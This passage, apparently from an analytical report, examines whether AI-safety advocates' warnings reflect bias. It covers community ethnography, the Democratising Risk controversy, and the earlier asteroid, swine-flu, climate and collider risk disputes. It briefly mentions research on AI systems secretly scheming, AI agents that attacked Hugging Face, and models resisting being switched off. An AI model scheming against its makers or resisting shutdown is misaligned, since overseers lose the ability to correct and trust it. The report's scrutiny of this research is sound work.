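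This is the most direct test of self-serving prediction in the field, and its result went against the self-serving explanation. But it tested for bias from the hope of living to see AI, and most risk advocates dread AI. Someone who wanted attention for a danger might predict it in 15 to 25 years, which is soon enough to matter to donors and far enough away to avoid refutation. An engineer who wanted funding for a machine might choose the same range, and an honest person with only a vague sense that the machine is neither close nor impossible might say roughly the same.

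The critic Émile Torres has cited a 2012 study, probably Armstrong and Sotala's, against AI Impacts. According to Breezy Scroll, Torres says that polls of AI experts have a poor record and that the study found experts' long-run predictions no more accurate than the public's. Armstrong and Sotala had claimed only that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. In 2016 Grace found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

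## Inside accounts and field studies of the community

Surveys record what people believe but not how they came to believe it. If everyone in a field had learned the same mistake from the same books, they would repeat it in a survey. To find a shared blind spot or pressure to conform, somebody has to look at how members of the field learn, argue and treat people who disagree.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying the AI safety community in 2022. Their study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), is an ethnography, a close description of how a group lives and works. It covers forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and community-building through web forums and career advice. Ahmed explains in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started with Bankman-Fried's Future Fund to find out who did AI safety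 work.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how a computer science student might join a campus group, read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, decide to work on risks from AI and take a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time, she reads safety papers on the community's forums. Ahmed says that members build on each other's forum papers very quickly and without peer review, because they think the problem is urgent. Many members had studied similar subjects, such as computing, engineering and mathematics, and had read the same few books. Ahmed and colleagues infer that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other.

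Ahmed told Overthink that the community's members have "very limited ways of knowing" and pick selectively from philosophy and geopolitics, but that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest". As a critic, she has little reason to exaggerate their sincerity, so this is good evidence against the charge of insincerity, at least for the researchers she met.

She also remembers people who wore effective altruist merchandise but said they weren't really effective altruists and just liked the community. She thinks many members want somewhere to discuss these subjects without stigma. Joshi would expect people in such a group to adopt beliefs partly to fit in. But people also join groups because nobody else takes a real problem seriously.

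### What the study lacks

Ahmed and colleagues did not examine other communities in depth, so while they can show that certain practices exist and how ideas travel through them, they can't show that AI safety researchers conform more than other people do. Economists also share textbooks, circulate papers before peer review and compete for prizes. To find out whether safety researchers are unusual, someone would have to observe another field in the same way and count, for example, how often newcomers contradict senior people and how many of those newcomers still get jobs.

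The study also cannot separate conformity from selection. A student who reads *Superintelligence* and joins a campus group may already have feared AI, in which case the group only introduced her to people who shared her fear.

Observers also bring expectations. Shazeda Ahmed, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, calls the ideas of AI safety "pretty niche" and worries that journalists on donor-funded fellowships are laundering them. The study appeared in a special issue on ideology and the consolidation of power, whose editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argue that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own journals. Researchers who expect ideology may notice agreement more readily than quarrels. A second study by people with different expectations would therefore be useful, but the first is still worth considering because anyone can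 look up the forum posts and reading lists.

### How varied the field is

Critics who call AI safety a closed circle also have to say which researchers they mean. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers about AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 papers they found. The most common of the eight kinds of risk in these papers was noise and outliers in data, such as wrongly labelled examples. The least common was undesirable behaviour, a category that includes whether an AI agent would let people correct it.

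Most of this research deals with ordinary engineering problems, and its authors need not be connected to effective altruism. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, the websites where many people worried about extinction publish. Their search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh could be right and so could Ahmed, because they looked at different people.

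The disagreement is partly about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple definition that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about the field. Under this broad definition, AI safety is not a uniform group of effective altruists. But a risk advocate who uses the definition to rebut the charge of uniformity can't then cite the 383 papers as a sign that engineers of every kind fear extinction.

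### Candidates for a shared blind spot

Some critics argue that the community's makeup gives it blind spots. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a complaint from researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study the harms of existing systems. They say that researchers in alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, are mostly highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, and so are ill-equipped to represent everyone else. The complaint matters most for questions of value, such as which harms deserve attention first. It is much less clear how a more varied group would change an estimate of whether a model will resist being switched off, and critics would still have to name what the group has missed.

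Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced AI for many years, says the field has adopted an "unconditional anthropomorphism that approaches dogma". By this he means the unexamined assumption that every sufficiently capable problem-solving system will resemble an animal. Animals descend from ancestors that each had to keep a single body alive to reproduce. AI systems have no such ancestry, so he thinks people have mistakenly treated a possibility as inevitable.

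A risk advocate can reply that the argument for instrumental convergence, and so for expecting AI to resist being switched off, doesn't depend on evolution. But it applies to systems with lasting aims, and Drexler denies that capable systems must have them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face suggest that some systems behave like agents with aims, but not that all capable systems will. AI researchers in Field's survey were divided on this question, so not everyone in the profession shares the assumption, though it could still be common among people who work on extinction risk.

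Christopher Summerfield and colleagues suspect a related error in research on whether AI systems "scheme", that is, secretly pursue aims their makers did not intend. Their 2025 paper, quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, compares this research with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They say that a small, tight-knit group writes most of the papers reporting such behaviour, and that worried researchers may over-interpret what they see. Their warning carries more weight because they take the risk of scheming seriously themselves.

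Transformer also describes habits that could preserve a blind spot. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher must win "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, said it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". Both practices save time, but they also make it harder for an outsider with different assumptions to be heard.

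Pressure inside AI companies may favour reassuring claims. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a "much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Members of the community also disagree in public. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the field's enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) "misguided", and he attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, donors and a leading company can make a line of research popular, though their influence did not stop him from criticising it.

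### *Democratising Risk*

The best-known criticism from inside the field concerns its moral assumptions. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the study of existential risk. They identify three beliefs behind it. Transhumanists see value in using technology to become more than human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, so in their view every additional happy life makes the world better. Strong longtermists hold that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what people do today.

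Together these beliefs can make a tiny risk look enormous. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate of 10 million billion future people, even if humanity never leaves Earth. If each of them counts as much as a living person, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. If only living people count, the same reduction is worth about 8,000 lives.

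The assumptions also affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach technological maturity, the highest feasible level of technology. As Cremer and Kemp point out, it would cover both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair, sustainable life without major technological progress. A defender could answer that two outcomes can belong to the same category without being equally bad. But the breadth of the category makes statistics harder to interpret, because someone who hears "a 10% existential risk" will probably think of deaths.

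Their evidence that these beliefs are unusual is uneven. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey, 90% of 760 members of a transhumanist association were male, but that is little evidence about people who study extinction. The authors concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanism if asked, and that an unrepresentative belief can still be correct. They want researchers to separate the study of extinction from theories about the ideal future, bring in more disciplines, and give the public a say in policy.

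If they are right about the blind spot, it matters much more to how risk advocates rank extinction against other problems than to whether AI is dangerous. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and who cares only about people now alive, the expected loss is about 800 million lives. She can call that a priority without holding any of the three beliefs, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million probably needs at least one of them.

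### What happened to the authors

Cremer described the paper's reception in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, in December 2021. She wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". She said senior scholars had told them privately that people who criticised central figures could lose their funding, and that some had tried to prevent publication. The published text was the 28th version. More than 20 people had reviewed it, about half chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She added that many effective altruists had responded with care and improved the arguments.

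Some of this is on the public record, and some rests on her memory.

| Claim | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Senior scholars tried to stop the paper | Cremer's recollection | Their names, their messages and what they did |
| The authors lost friends and collaborators | Cremer's recollection | The other people's accounts |
| Reviewers who identified more with effective altruism reacted worse | Her impression of about 20 reviewers | Any count or scores |
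| Donors would punish critics | Fears that scholars expressed in private; the authors did not know if they were justified | A grant that somebody lost |
| Donors said they would not | Public comments under the post | Their later decisions about critics |
| The paper found a publisher | A chapter in a 2024 book | Nothing |

The funders answered quickly. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, apologised and offered to fund serious criticism. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that the paper would not count as "a black mark" in his decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy said whoever had predicted a bad reaction did not speak for the organisation. The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, wanted to pay for such work.

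These assurances are weak evidence about past conduct, because a funder who intended to punish critics would probably have written much the same. But critics can quote them later as a public promise. People may also keep quiet even if no donor punishes anyone, simply because senior scholars guess what donors would dislike and advise younger colleagues accordingly. The younger researchers then can't tell whether a warning is well founded.

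Other commenters criticized the paper itself. One called it "poorly argued", with too many topics and too many assertions resting on a citation or two. The commenter was also surprised that it ignored the case for differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Cremer had complained that the field accepted this idea on almost no peer-reviewed evidence while demanding far more from her. If the paper was weak, that could also explain the reviewers' hostility. To test which explanation is right, someone would need to show reviewers papers of similar quality, some with orthodox conclusions and some with unorthodox ones.

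The same commenter argued that if wrong arguments would do harm, funders have a responsibility to "reduce their reach", but added that this did not mean anyone should cut off Cremer and Kemp. Several people objected. One wrote that it would support the paper's claims if strong forms of this opinion proved more common than expected. The exchange is a small documented example of both the attitude Cremer described and resistance to it.

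The argument continued for years. When members of the forum asked later critics for examples of work that fear had suppressed, the critics answered that there would be few, because fear keeps such work from appearing. That is true, but examples would also be scarce if nobody were afraid. An anonymous survey could give better evidence by asking grant recipients whether they had withheld criticism of a donor's views in the past year, and asking cancer researchers the same question for comparison.

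### Why good opponents are scarce

Cremer and Kemp could criticise the field in detail because they worked in it. Outside critics are often less careful, because of who chooses to write this kind of criticism. People who believe AI may kill everyone have a strong reason to spend their careers on the problem, while most people who think the danger is imaginary work on something else. Those who do attack the idea at length tend to have some further motive, such as moral anger, party politics, dislike of a particular person, or enjoyment of mocking a strange belief. Such motives tend to produce hostile or hasty work, whether or not the critic is right.

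Suppose half of 1,000 equally able experts are worried about AI, and 1 in 10 of the worried experts writes a serious essay on the subject, compared with 1 in 100 of the others. Readers will find 50 essays from the worried side and 5 from the other. Even if every writer puts in the same effort, the best essay will come from the worried side ten times out of eleven. A student who compares the best work of each side may therefore conclude that AI is dangerous when she has mostly learned which experts cared enough to write. The poor quality of critics' essays is therefore only weak evidence that risk advocates are right.

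The gap could narrow if governments adopt strict rules, because AI companies would then have good reason to pay skilled sceptics, who would also have a conflict of interest.

### Paying for criticism

Prize contests can draw out good arguments that people would otherwise not bother to write. Effective altruists held an open contest for criticism of their movement in 2022, with $100,000 in prizes, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest gave its first prizes to essays arguing for less alarm about AI. Contests are poor at uncovering hidden facts, as effective altruists learned when FTX collapsed about two months after the 2022 contest closed to entries. They also depend on the judges, who may not recognise a good objection to an assumption they all share.

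It is unknown whether the 2023 contest changed any grants. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety kept growing, but it might have grown faster without the contest. Judges could show the effect by publishing their own risk estimates from before and after reading the entries. A prize is also a weaker incentive than a salary, since a sceptic may work for a month and win nothing while a risk advocate is paid either way. Ahmed and colleagues count prize competitions among the practices that hold the community together, because newcomers learn from them which questions matter.

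Interviews are an easier way to gather criticism. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked participants whether the AI safety community had made big mistakes, and told them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. That instruction should make participants less likely to repeat other people's views, but it can't remove an assumption they absorbed years earlier.

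### Disclosing ties

Published disclosures help with a different problem, concealed ties. A Transformer article that criticises the circle Coefficient Giving funds discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. Cremer and Kemp list major gifts to the field in a footnote, including gifts to Cremer's institute, and mention that Tallinn co-founded Kemp's. Disclosure has let outsiders trace the money, as The American Conservative did. But everyone in Cremer's account already knew who the donors were, and she says that was why people were afraid. Disclosing who paid for a paper also doesn't show which assumptions its author shares with colleagues.

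### A code for safety research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) offers the most detailed remedy. It proposes eight principles, with a scoring system, for papers that make claims about safety. Researchers would have to disclose their methods, report worst cases as well as averages, and let independent teams check their results. The proposal also has rules for withholding dangerous or commercially confidential details. It is meant to let other people check the evidence and would not certify any AI system as safe.

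In a pilot study, Navaie scored ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, which counts in the field's favour. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

Zero out of ten is a striking result from a small sample. If a quarter of all alignment papers contained such a check, a random sample of ten would include none about 6% of the time. If a tenth did, it would happen 35% of the time. The measure also disadvantages new work, because a replication normally comes after the paper it tests. Like the ethnography, the pilot can't show that alignment researchers check each other less than other AI researchers do, because Navaie scored only alignment papers.

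Navaie also reports an audit of eight papers in which the scores agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This suggests people can apply the code consistently. Nobody has yet shown that following it makes research more accurate, and Navaie proposes four stages of further validation.

Independent checks would catch a fluke or a badly run experiment, and they might have exposed some over-interpreted reports of scheming. Drexler's complaint is harder to settle this way, because a second team could reproduce every number and still describe the model as if it were an animal, unless some of the team doubted that description from the start.

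## Earlier cases in which risk experts were accused of self-interest

Critics accused other experts of bias long before they accused people who warn about AI. In some of those disputes, later measurements showed roughly how large the danger was, so we can check whether experts who had an interest in a conclusion also got it wrong.

### Asteroids

In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union dissolved, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory hosted a meeting on how to intercept an asteroid heading for Earth. The same year, a NASA committee led by the astronomer David Morrison proposed six new telescopes to look for such asteroids, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. Sceptics suspected both groups of self-interest, believing that the astronomers wanted telescopes and the weapons scientists needed new work.

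*Colliding Worlds* (Mellor 2007) is the fullest academic version of the charge. It describes a small group of astronomers who spent some twenty years promoting the idea that an asteroid impact could destroy civilisation. They repeatedly met scientists from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, despite concerns about putting weapons in space. Mellor explains this more by the stories the astronomers told than by money. Once they described asteroids as a threat that technology could defeat, she argues, the story was incomplete without a weapon. In this report's terms, that is closer to a shared blind spot than to insincerity.

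The astronomers and the weapons laboratories wanted different things, however. Astronomers could get their telescopes without anyone building a bomb. In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that anyone able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it, and that this might be the greater danger. They probably would not have published that warning if they were merely supplying the weapons laboratories with an excuse.

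Mellor studied how scientists talked about the asteroid risk, but sky surveys are a better guide to its size. Morrison's committee had estimated that about 2,100 asteroids more than a kilometre across came near Earth's orbit, and said the true number might be half or twice that. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90% of them within ten years. By 2011 the team behind NEOWISE, a space-based infrared survey, had estimated the total at about 981, of which astronomers had already found 911. None of those found was on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years.

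The early estimate was about twice the true number, an error that favored the astronomers' interests but was roughly within the range they had given. The estimated danger fell by much more than half because astronomers also tracked most of the asteroids and found them harmless. Suppose 2,000 asteroids would carry 100 units of risk. If only 1,000 exist, the risk is 50 units, and if astronomers then track 900 of those and find them harmless, 5 units remain. Of the 95-unit drop, 50 units come from correcting the overestimate and 45 from checking asteroids that had been a reasonable worry until then.

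The astronomers also asked for telescopes that could prove them wrong, which counts in their favour. A survey that found no dangerous asteroid would have removed the best argument for funding them, at least until they proposed looking for smaller ones, as they later did. NASA never built the six telescopes and relied mainly on existing ones, including an Air Force telescope designed for tracking satellites.

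A warning that comes to nothing was not necessarily exaggerated, as a more recent case shows. Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that they first gave it a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The estimate rose to about 3% in February 2025 and then fell almost to zero. Swinburne University of Technology's *From asteroid mining to space rustling* attributes the drop to later measurements.

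An honest estimate of an asteroid's chance of hitting Earth often rises before it falls. At first the asteroid might pass anywhere within a wide band, of which Earth takes up, for example, 1.3%. If better observations shrink the band to less than half its width and Earth is still inside, Earth now takes up about 3%. With further observations the band usually shrinks until Earth is outside it. A critic who saw only the rise might have suspected astronomers of trying to attract interest, but the same calculation produced both the rise and the fall.

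### Swine flu

On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of H1N1 influenza, or swine flu. The declaration triggered contracts that committed governments to buy vaccines, and drug companies had spent about $4 billion developing one. A year later the virus had killed far fewer people than governments had prepared for, and billions of dollars' worth of antiviral drugs lay unused in warehouses.

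Critics accused WHO's advisers of exaggerating the danger of pandemic influenza to benefit drug companies. *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, examined the advisers' ties to those companies. In guidance published in 2004, WHO had told countries that were considering antivirals to stockpile them in advance. The influenza expert Fred Hayden wrote the annex containing that advice, and he confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The experts who wrote two other annexes had also received money from drug companies. WHO disclosed none of these payments in the guidance. A working group that helped to prepare WHO's 1999 pandemic plan got all its funding from Roche and other manufacturers of influenza drugs.

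WHO also kept secret the names of all but one of the 16 members of the Emergency Committee, which advised on the declaration. It said this protected them from outside influence. Cohen and Carter identified three of the members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from GlaxoSmithKline in 2009.

The BMJ editorial *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu* acknowledges that these scientists had generally been open about their ties in other settings, such as medical journals. The failure to disclose was mainly WHO's. Medical Xpress (2010) also pointed out that Cohen and Carter gave no direct evidence that the payments had changed anyone's advice.

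Politicians were harsher. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly approved a report by the British MP Paul Flynn that criticised WHO's secrecy and blamed the handling of the flu pandemic for unjustified fear and "waste of huge sums of public money". CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* notes that WHO had repeatedly rejected claims of undue influence. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, wrote that commercial interests had not entered her decisions "for one second" (Mara 2010, *WHO’s Chan Responds To Allegations Of Misconduct On Flu Pandemic*). Her denial is weak evidence, since she would probably have written it whether or not it was true.

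WHO asked a panel of 29 experts, chaired by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its conduct. Cohen and Carter objected that 13 of them were on the WHO roster from which the Emergency Committee was drawn, and that one was that committee's chairman.

The Fineberg panel, which reported in May 2011, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence WHO's decisions, and it said that no critic had produced direct evidence of this. Five members of the Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest, but WHO had thought none serious enough to exclude them. The panel did criticise WHO for keeping the committee members' names secret, for weak rules on conflicts of interest and for failing to measure severity consistently. A panel that wanted to protect WHO would probably have been gentler. Its finding is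 good evidence against a corrupt bargain but weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because the files would not show whether an expert thought well of a drug partly because its maker had treated him well.

Whether the experts were wrong depends on the claim, but WHO was much closer than its critics on the spread of the virus. It had estimated that about 2 billion people might catch it. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer told Cohen and Carter that this estimate had no scientific basis and that only one or two people in 1,000 had been infected during the winter in Australia and New Zealand. But that is roughly the share who tested positive in a laboratory, and most people with flu are never tested. Researchers who later looked for antibodies in blood samples from 19 countries estimated that about 24% of people had been infected, which would be some 1.6 billion worldwide. WHO staff took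 part in that study, but the samples came from many separate teams.

The forecasts of deaths were much less accurate. WHO's planning figure for a future pandemic had been 2 million to 7.4 million deaths. A team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that H1N1 killed about 284,000 people in its first year (range 152,000 to 575,000). But the planning figure was based on earlier pandemics and dated from years before H1N1 appeared. On the day of the declaration, Chan said she expected moderate severity, at least at first. A month earlier, WHO had removed the words "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a description of pandemics. This looked suspicious, but WHO's formal alert levels had depended on how far a virus spread rather than how many people it killed.

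The experts' advice about drugs has held up least well and was also the most exposed to company money. Hayden had helped write a Roche-sponsored study that claimed Tamiflu reduced hospital admissions by 60%. In 2014, after finally obtaining the full trial reports, the Cochrane Collaboration found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. A 2015 analysis did find fewer admissions among patients with confirmed influenza, but Roche had indirectly paid for it and Monto was a co-author.

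Even here, money isn't the only possible explanation, because people who are frightened of a disease can overrate a remedy without anyone paying them. In 1999 an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration voted 13 to 4 against approving zanamivir, a similar drug made by GlaxoSmithKline, and the agency's managers overruled it. Michael Elashoff, the agency's statistician on the case, told Cohen and Carter that the managers would feel better with something on the market if a pandemic came.

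### Climate change

In November 2009 somebody stole and published more than 1,000 emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, which maintains one of the main records of global temperature. Opponents of climate policy had long said that scientists exaggerated global warming to keep their grants, and they claimed the emails proved it. In the most famous email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline".

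The decline was in some tree-ring records, which match thermometer readings for earlier decades but fall after about 1960, while thermometer readings rise. In a graph for the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve without marking where one ended and the other began.

Several inquiries followed. A House of Commons committee largely cleared Jones but criticised the university for refusing to share data. A scientific panel under Lord Oxburgh read 11 of the unit's papers and found no deliberate malpractice, though it was surprised that the researchers hadn't worked more closely with statisticians. The longest inquiry, under the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt. It also found that they had consistently failed to be open enough, and that the 1999 graph was misleading.

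Critics then accused the investigators. Oxburgh had business interests in wind power and carbon capture, and one member of Russell's team had worked at the University of East Anglia for many years. Both objections were reasonable, but anyone who distrusted Russell could repeat one of his team's tests. The team downloaded temperature readings from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days and got much the same warming trend.

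Some doubters compiled temperature records of their own. The physicist Richard Muller, who had criticised climate researchers, set up Berkeley Earth to build a new one, and a foundation run by Charles Koch, an oil billionaire who opposed climate regulation, gave it $150,000. In 2011 Muller's team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, in line with the existing records. John Christy and Roy Spencer, two of the best-known sceptical climate scientists, maintain a satellite record that shows slower warming than thermometers do, but still about 0.15°C per decade. These people had no obvious interest in confirming the East Anglia results, so their agreement is much better evidence than another inquiry would have been.

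None of the inquiries asked whether the hope of grants had pushed climate scientists towards alarm. If the profession had exaggerated for money, its old forecasts should have overestimated warming. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, within the margin of error. Climate projections also depend on guesses about future emissions, which are not a matter of climate science. After the team corrected for wrong guesses, 14 matched, and the projections showed no general tendency to overestimate or underestimate warming.

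The most famous projection, the main scenario that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, was among those that overestimated warming. It was too high by about half, mostly because it assumed higher levels of methane and other gases than the world reached. Another projection was nearly perfect, so picking a single projection could have supported either a charge of alarmism or a defense against it.

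Hausfather and his colleagues are climate scientists themselves, but others can check their result because the old projections had been in print for years and the temperature records are public. It does not vindicate everything climate scientists or campaigners have said. Someone can predict temperatures correctly and still exaggerate what warming will do to people, and an accurate temperature forecast does not support a claim that warming will cause human extinction.

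### Particle colliders

Physicists who assessed the safety of particle colliders had an interest in finding no danger. In 1999 the Brookhaven laboratory was about to start a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that could convert everything it touched into more of the same, until the Earth was a ball about a hundred metres across. A few years later people worried that the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was building in Europe, might produce a black hole. Even the serious critics thought a disaster very unlikely.

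*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) found that every major safety assessment had at least one author with ties to a laboratory whose experiments were in question. Eric Johnson, a law professor, writes that there would have been an enormous scandal if a drug company had relied on a panel of its own employees to declare a product safe. According to his later paper, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the judge Richard Posner also objected that all four members of Brookhaven's panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own theories.

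CERN's 2008 report has five authors. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, says that all five came from CERN's theory division, but the title page places one, Igor Tkachev, at an institute in Moscow. This error hardly weakens his point, because the paper the report relied on most had two authors, one employed by CERN and the other about to take up a visiting post there. Disinterested experts would have been hard to find, since CERN says that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. WHO had a similar difficulty, because the people who knew most about influenza drugs had often worked with the companies that made them.

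Outsiders can follow the physicists' main argument. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) starts from cosmic rays, which are particles from space that strike the Earth, some with more energy than any collision in the LHC.

1. The two main detectors were expected to record about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over the life of the experiments.
2. More than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth since it formed.
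3. Nature has therefore run the whole experiment here more than 100,000 times, and the Earth still exists.

Ellis and colleagues discuss a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. They answer that a charged black hole would stop inside the Earth anyway, and that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have also survived, are dense enough to stop even an uncharged one. They also expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost immediately, as Stephen Hawking predicted, though nobody has observed such evaporation.

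Johnson is suspicious because the reasons for reassurance kept changing. In 1999 physicists said no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, CERN's collider could. A 2003 report relied on the argument that such black holes would evaporate, and the next year a prominent physicist questioned whether evaporation happens. The argument from dense stars followed in 2008. Johnson overstates the change when he writes that CERN had by then stopped relying on evaporation, since the 2008 report still uses it alongside the new argument. He also quotes John Ellis, that report's first author, as calling the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". Ellis's reason was that the cosmic-ray argument answers every new worry. He may well be right, but a reviewer who is already sure of the answer is a poor choice for finding a mistake.

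And there were mistakes. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent went through the two Brookhaven assessments, and Johnson reports what he found.

- Brookhaven's panel derived a ceiling on the risk from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays and called it "a comfortable margin of error". Kent worked out that the ceiling was about 1 in 10,000. With seven billion people alive, a risk that high would mean 700,000 expected deaths. After he objected, the panel refined its calculation to 1 in 100,000 and dropped the word "comfortable".
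- Three physicists at CERN wrote that it was safe to run the Brookhaven machine for 500 million years. Their analysis had actually given a ceiling of 1 in 500 million for each year. Over 500 million years, that ceiling would allow a 63% chance of disaster.
- Brookhaven's panel then described the CERN result as 100 million times better than safety required. By that standard, a machine likely to destroy the Earth within about five years would count as safe.

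These figures are upper limits, and the true risk could have been zero. But all three errors made the experiments sound safer, as one would expect if the authors had checked welcome results less carefully than unwelcome ones. Kent and Johnson were looking for errors in that direction, however, so they may have missed others. Both critics also overlooked an error that suited their own case. Kent's published paper gave the limit as 1 in 5,000, twice the correct figure, and Johnson, a lawyer, repeated it in 2009. Johnson later tried to derive the number himself, failed and contacted Kent, who corrected it.

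Mistakes matter more when the calculated risk is tiny, as Johnson explains in a 2017 chapter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety report puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. A second, independent argument is therefore more valuable than a more precise estimate from the first.

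Defenders of the colliders often ask why physicists would risk killing their own children. Johnson answers that critics suspect physicists of accepting a higher risk than other people would, not of wanting a disaster. He compares them to the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the upper deck of a space shuttle to enjoy the view during re-entry, though his job was to be near the escape hatch in case the crew had to bail out. Mullane shared the extra danger with the crew but was the only one who got the view. An AI executive who says he would die with everyone else is in much the same position.

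Colliders have now run for many years without harm, which is some reassurance but not proof that they are safe. If a strangelet formed, it might grow inside the Earth for decades before anyone noticed. And if a collider had destroyed the world, nobody would be left to record it, so anyone who examines the safety record of colliders will always find no such disaster in it.

Judges dismissed the lawsuits over the Large Hadron Collider on grounds such as lack of jurisdiction, and no court has ruled on the physics. CERN's spokesman says in Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* that its safety reviews were routine and began before anyone sued. Johnson thinks judges could assess such a case without settling the physics, by asking whether the underlying theory is stable, whether the scientists have made errors, whether group pressure has discouraged doubt and who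 stands to gain. Physics World reports that he does not want to shut the collider down. He has said that the risk of a black hole does not keep him awake at night, but that the safety work lacks independence.

### Which procedures worked

| Case | Interest | What the experts got wrong | What did most to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Telescopes; work for weapons laboratories | Estimated about twice as many large asteroids as exist | Surveys of the sky |
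| Swine flu | Payments from drug companies | Planned for far more deaths; probably overrated the drugs; about right on the spread | Blood samples, studies of deaths, full trial reports |
| Climate | Research grants | Some projections too high and some too low, with no general lean | Separate temperature records; scored projections |
| Colliders | Running the experiment | Several errors that made it sound safer; none known that reverses the conclusion | Cosmic rays, in part |

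Disclosing interests did not settle any of these disputes. When WHO finally published its advisers' ties, readers could see whose advice to check, but the disclosure didn't show whether that advice was wrong. The particle physicists were accused of self-interest even though their papers had listed their affiliations from the start.

Outside reviews did better on questions of conduct, such as whether Jones had invented data or whether companies had influenced WHO's decisions. They could not establish how large a danger was, and in both cases critics accused the reviewers of having conflicts of interest themselves. Reviewers were most convincing when they did work that others could repeat, such as Russell's two-day temperature calculation or Kent's arithmetic.

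Measurement settled most of the questions that were settled, and it did not always require a disaster to happen first. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit a century ahead, even though nobody has seen a large one destroy a civilisation. Climate scientists can compare each decade's warming with earlier projections. Physicists can use cosmic-ray collisions as a natural version of their collider experiments.

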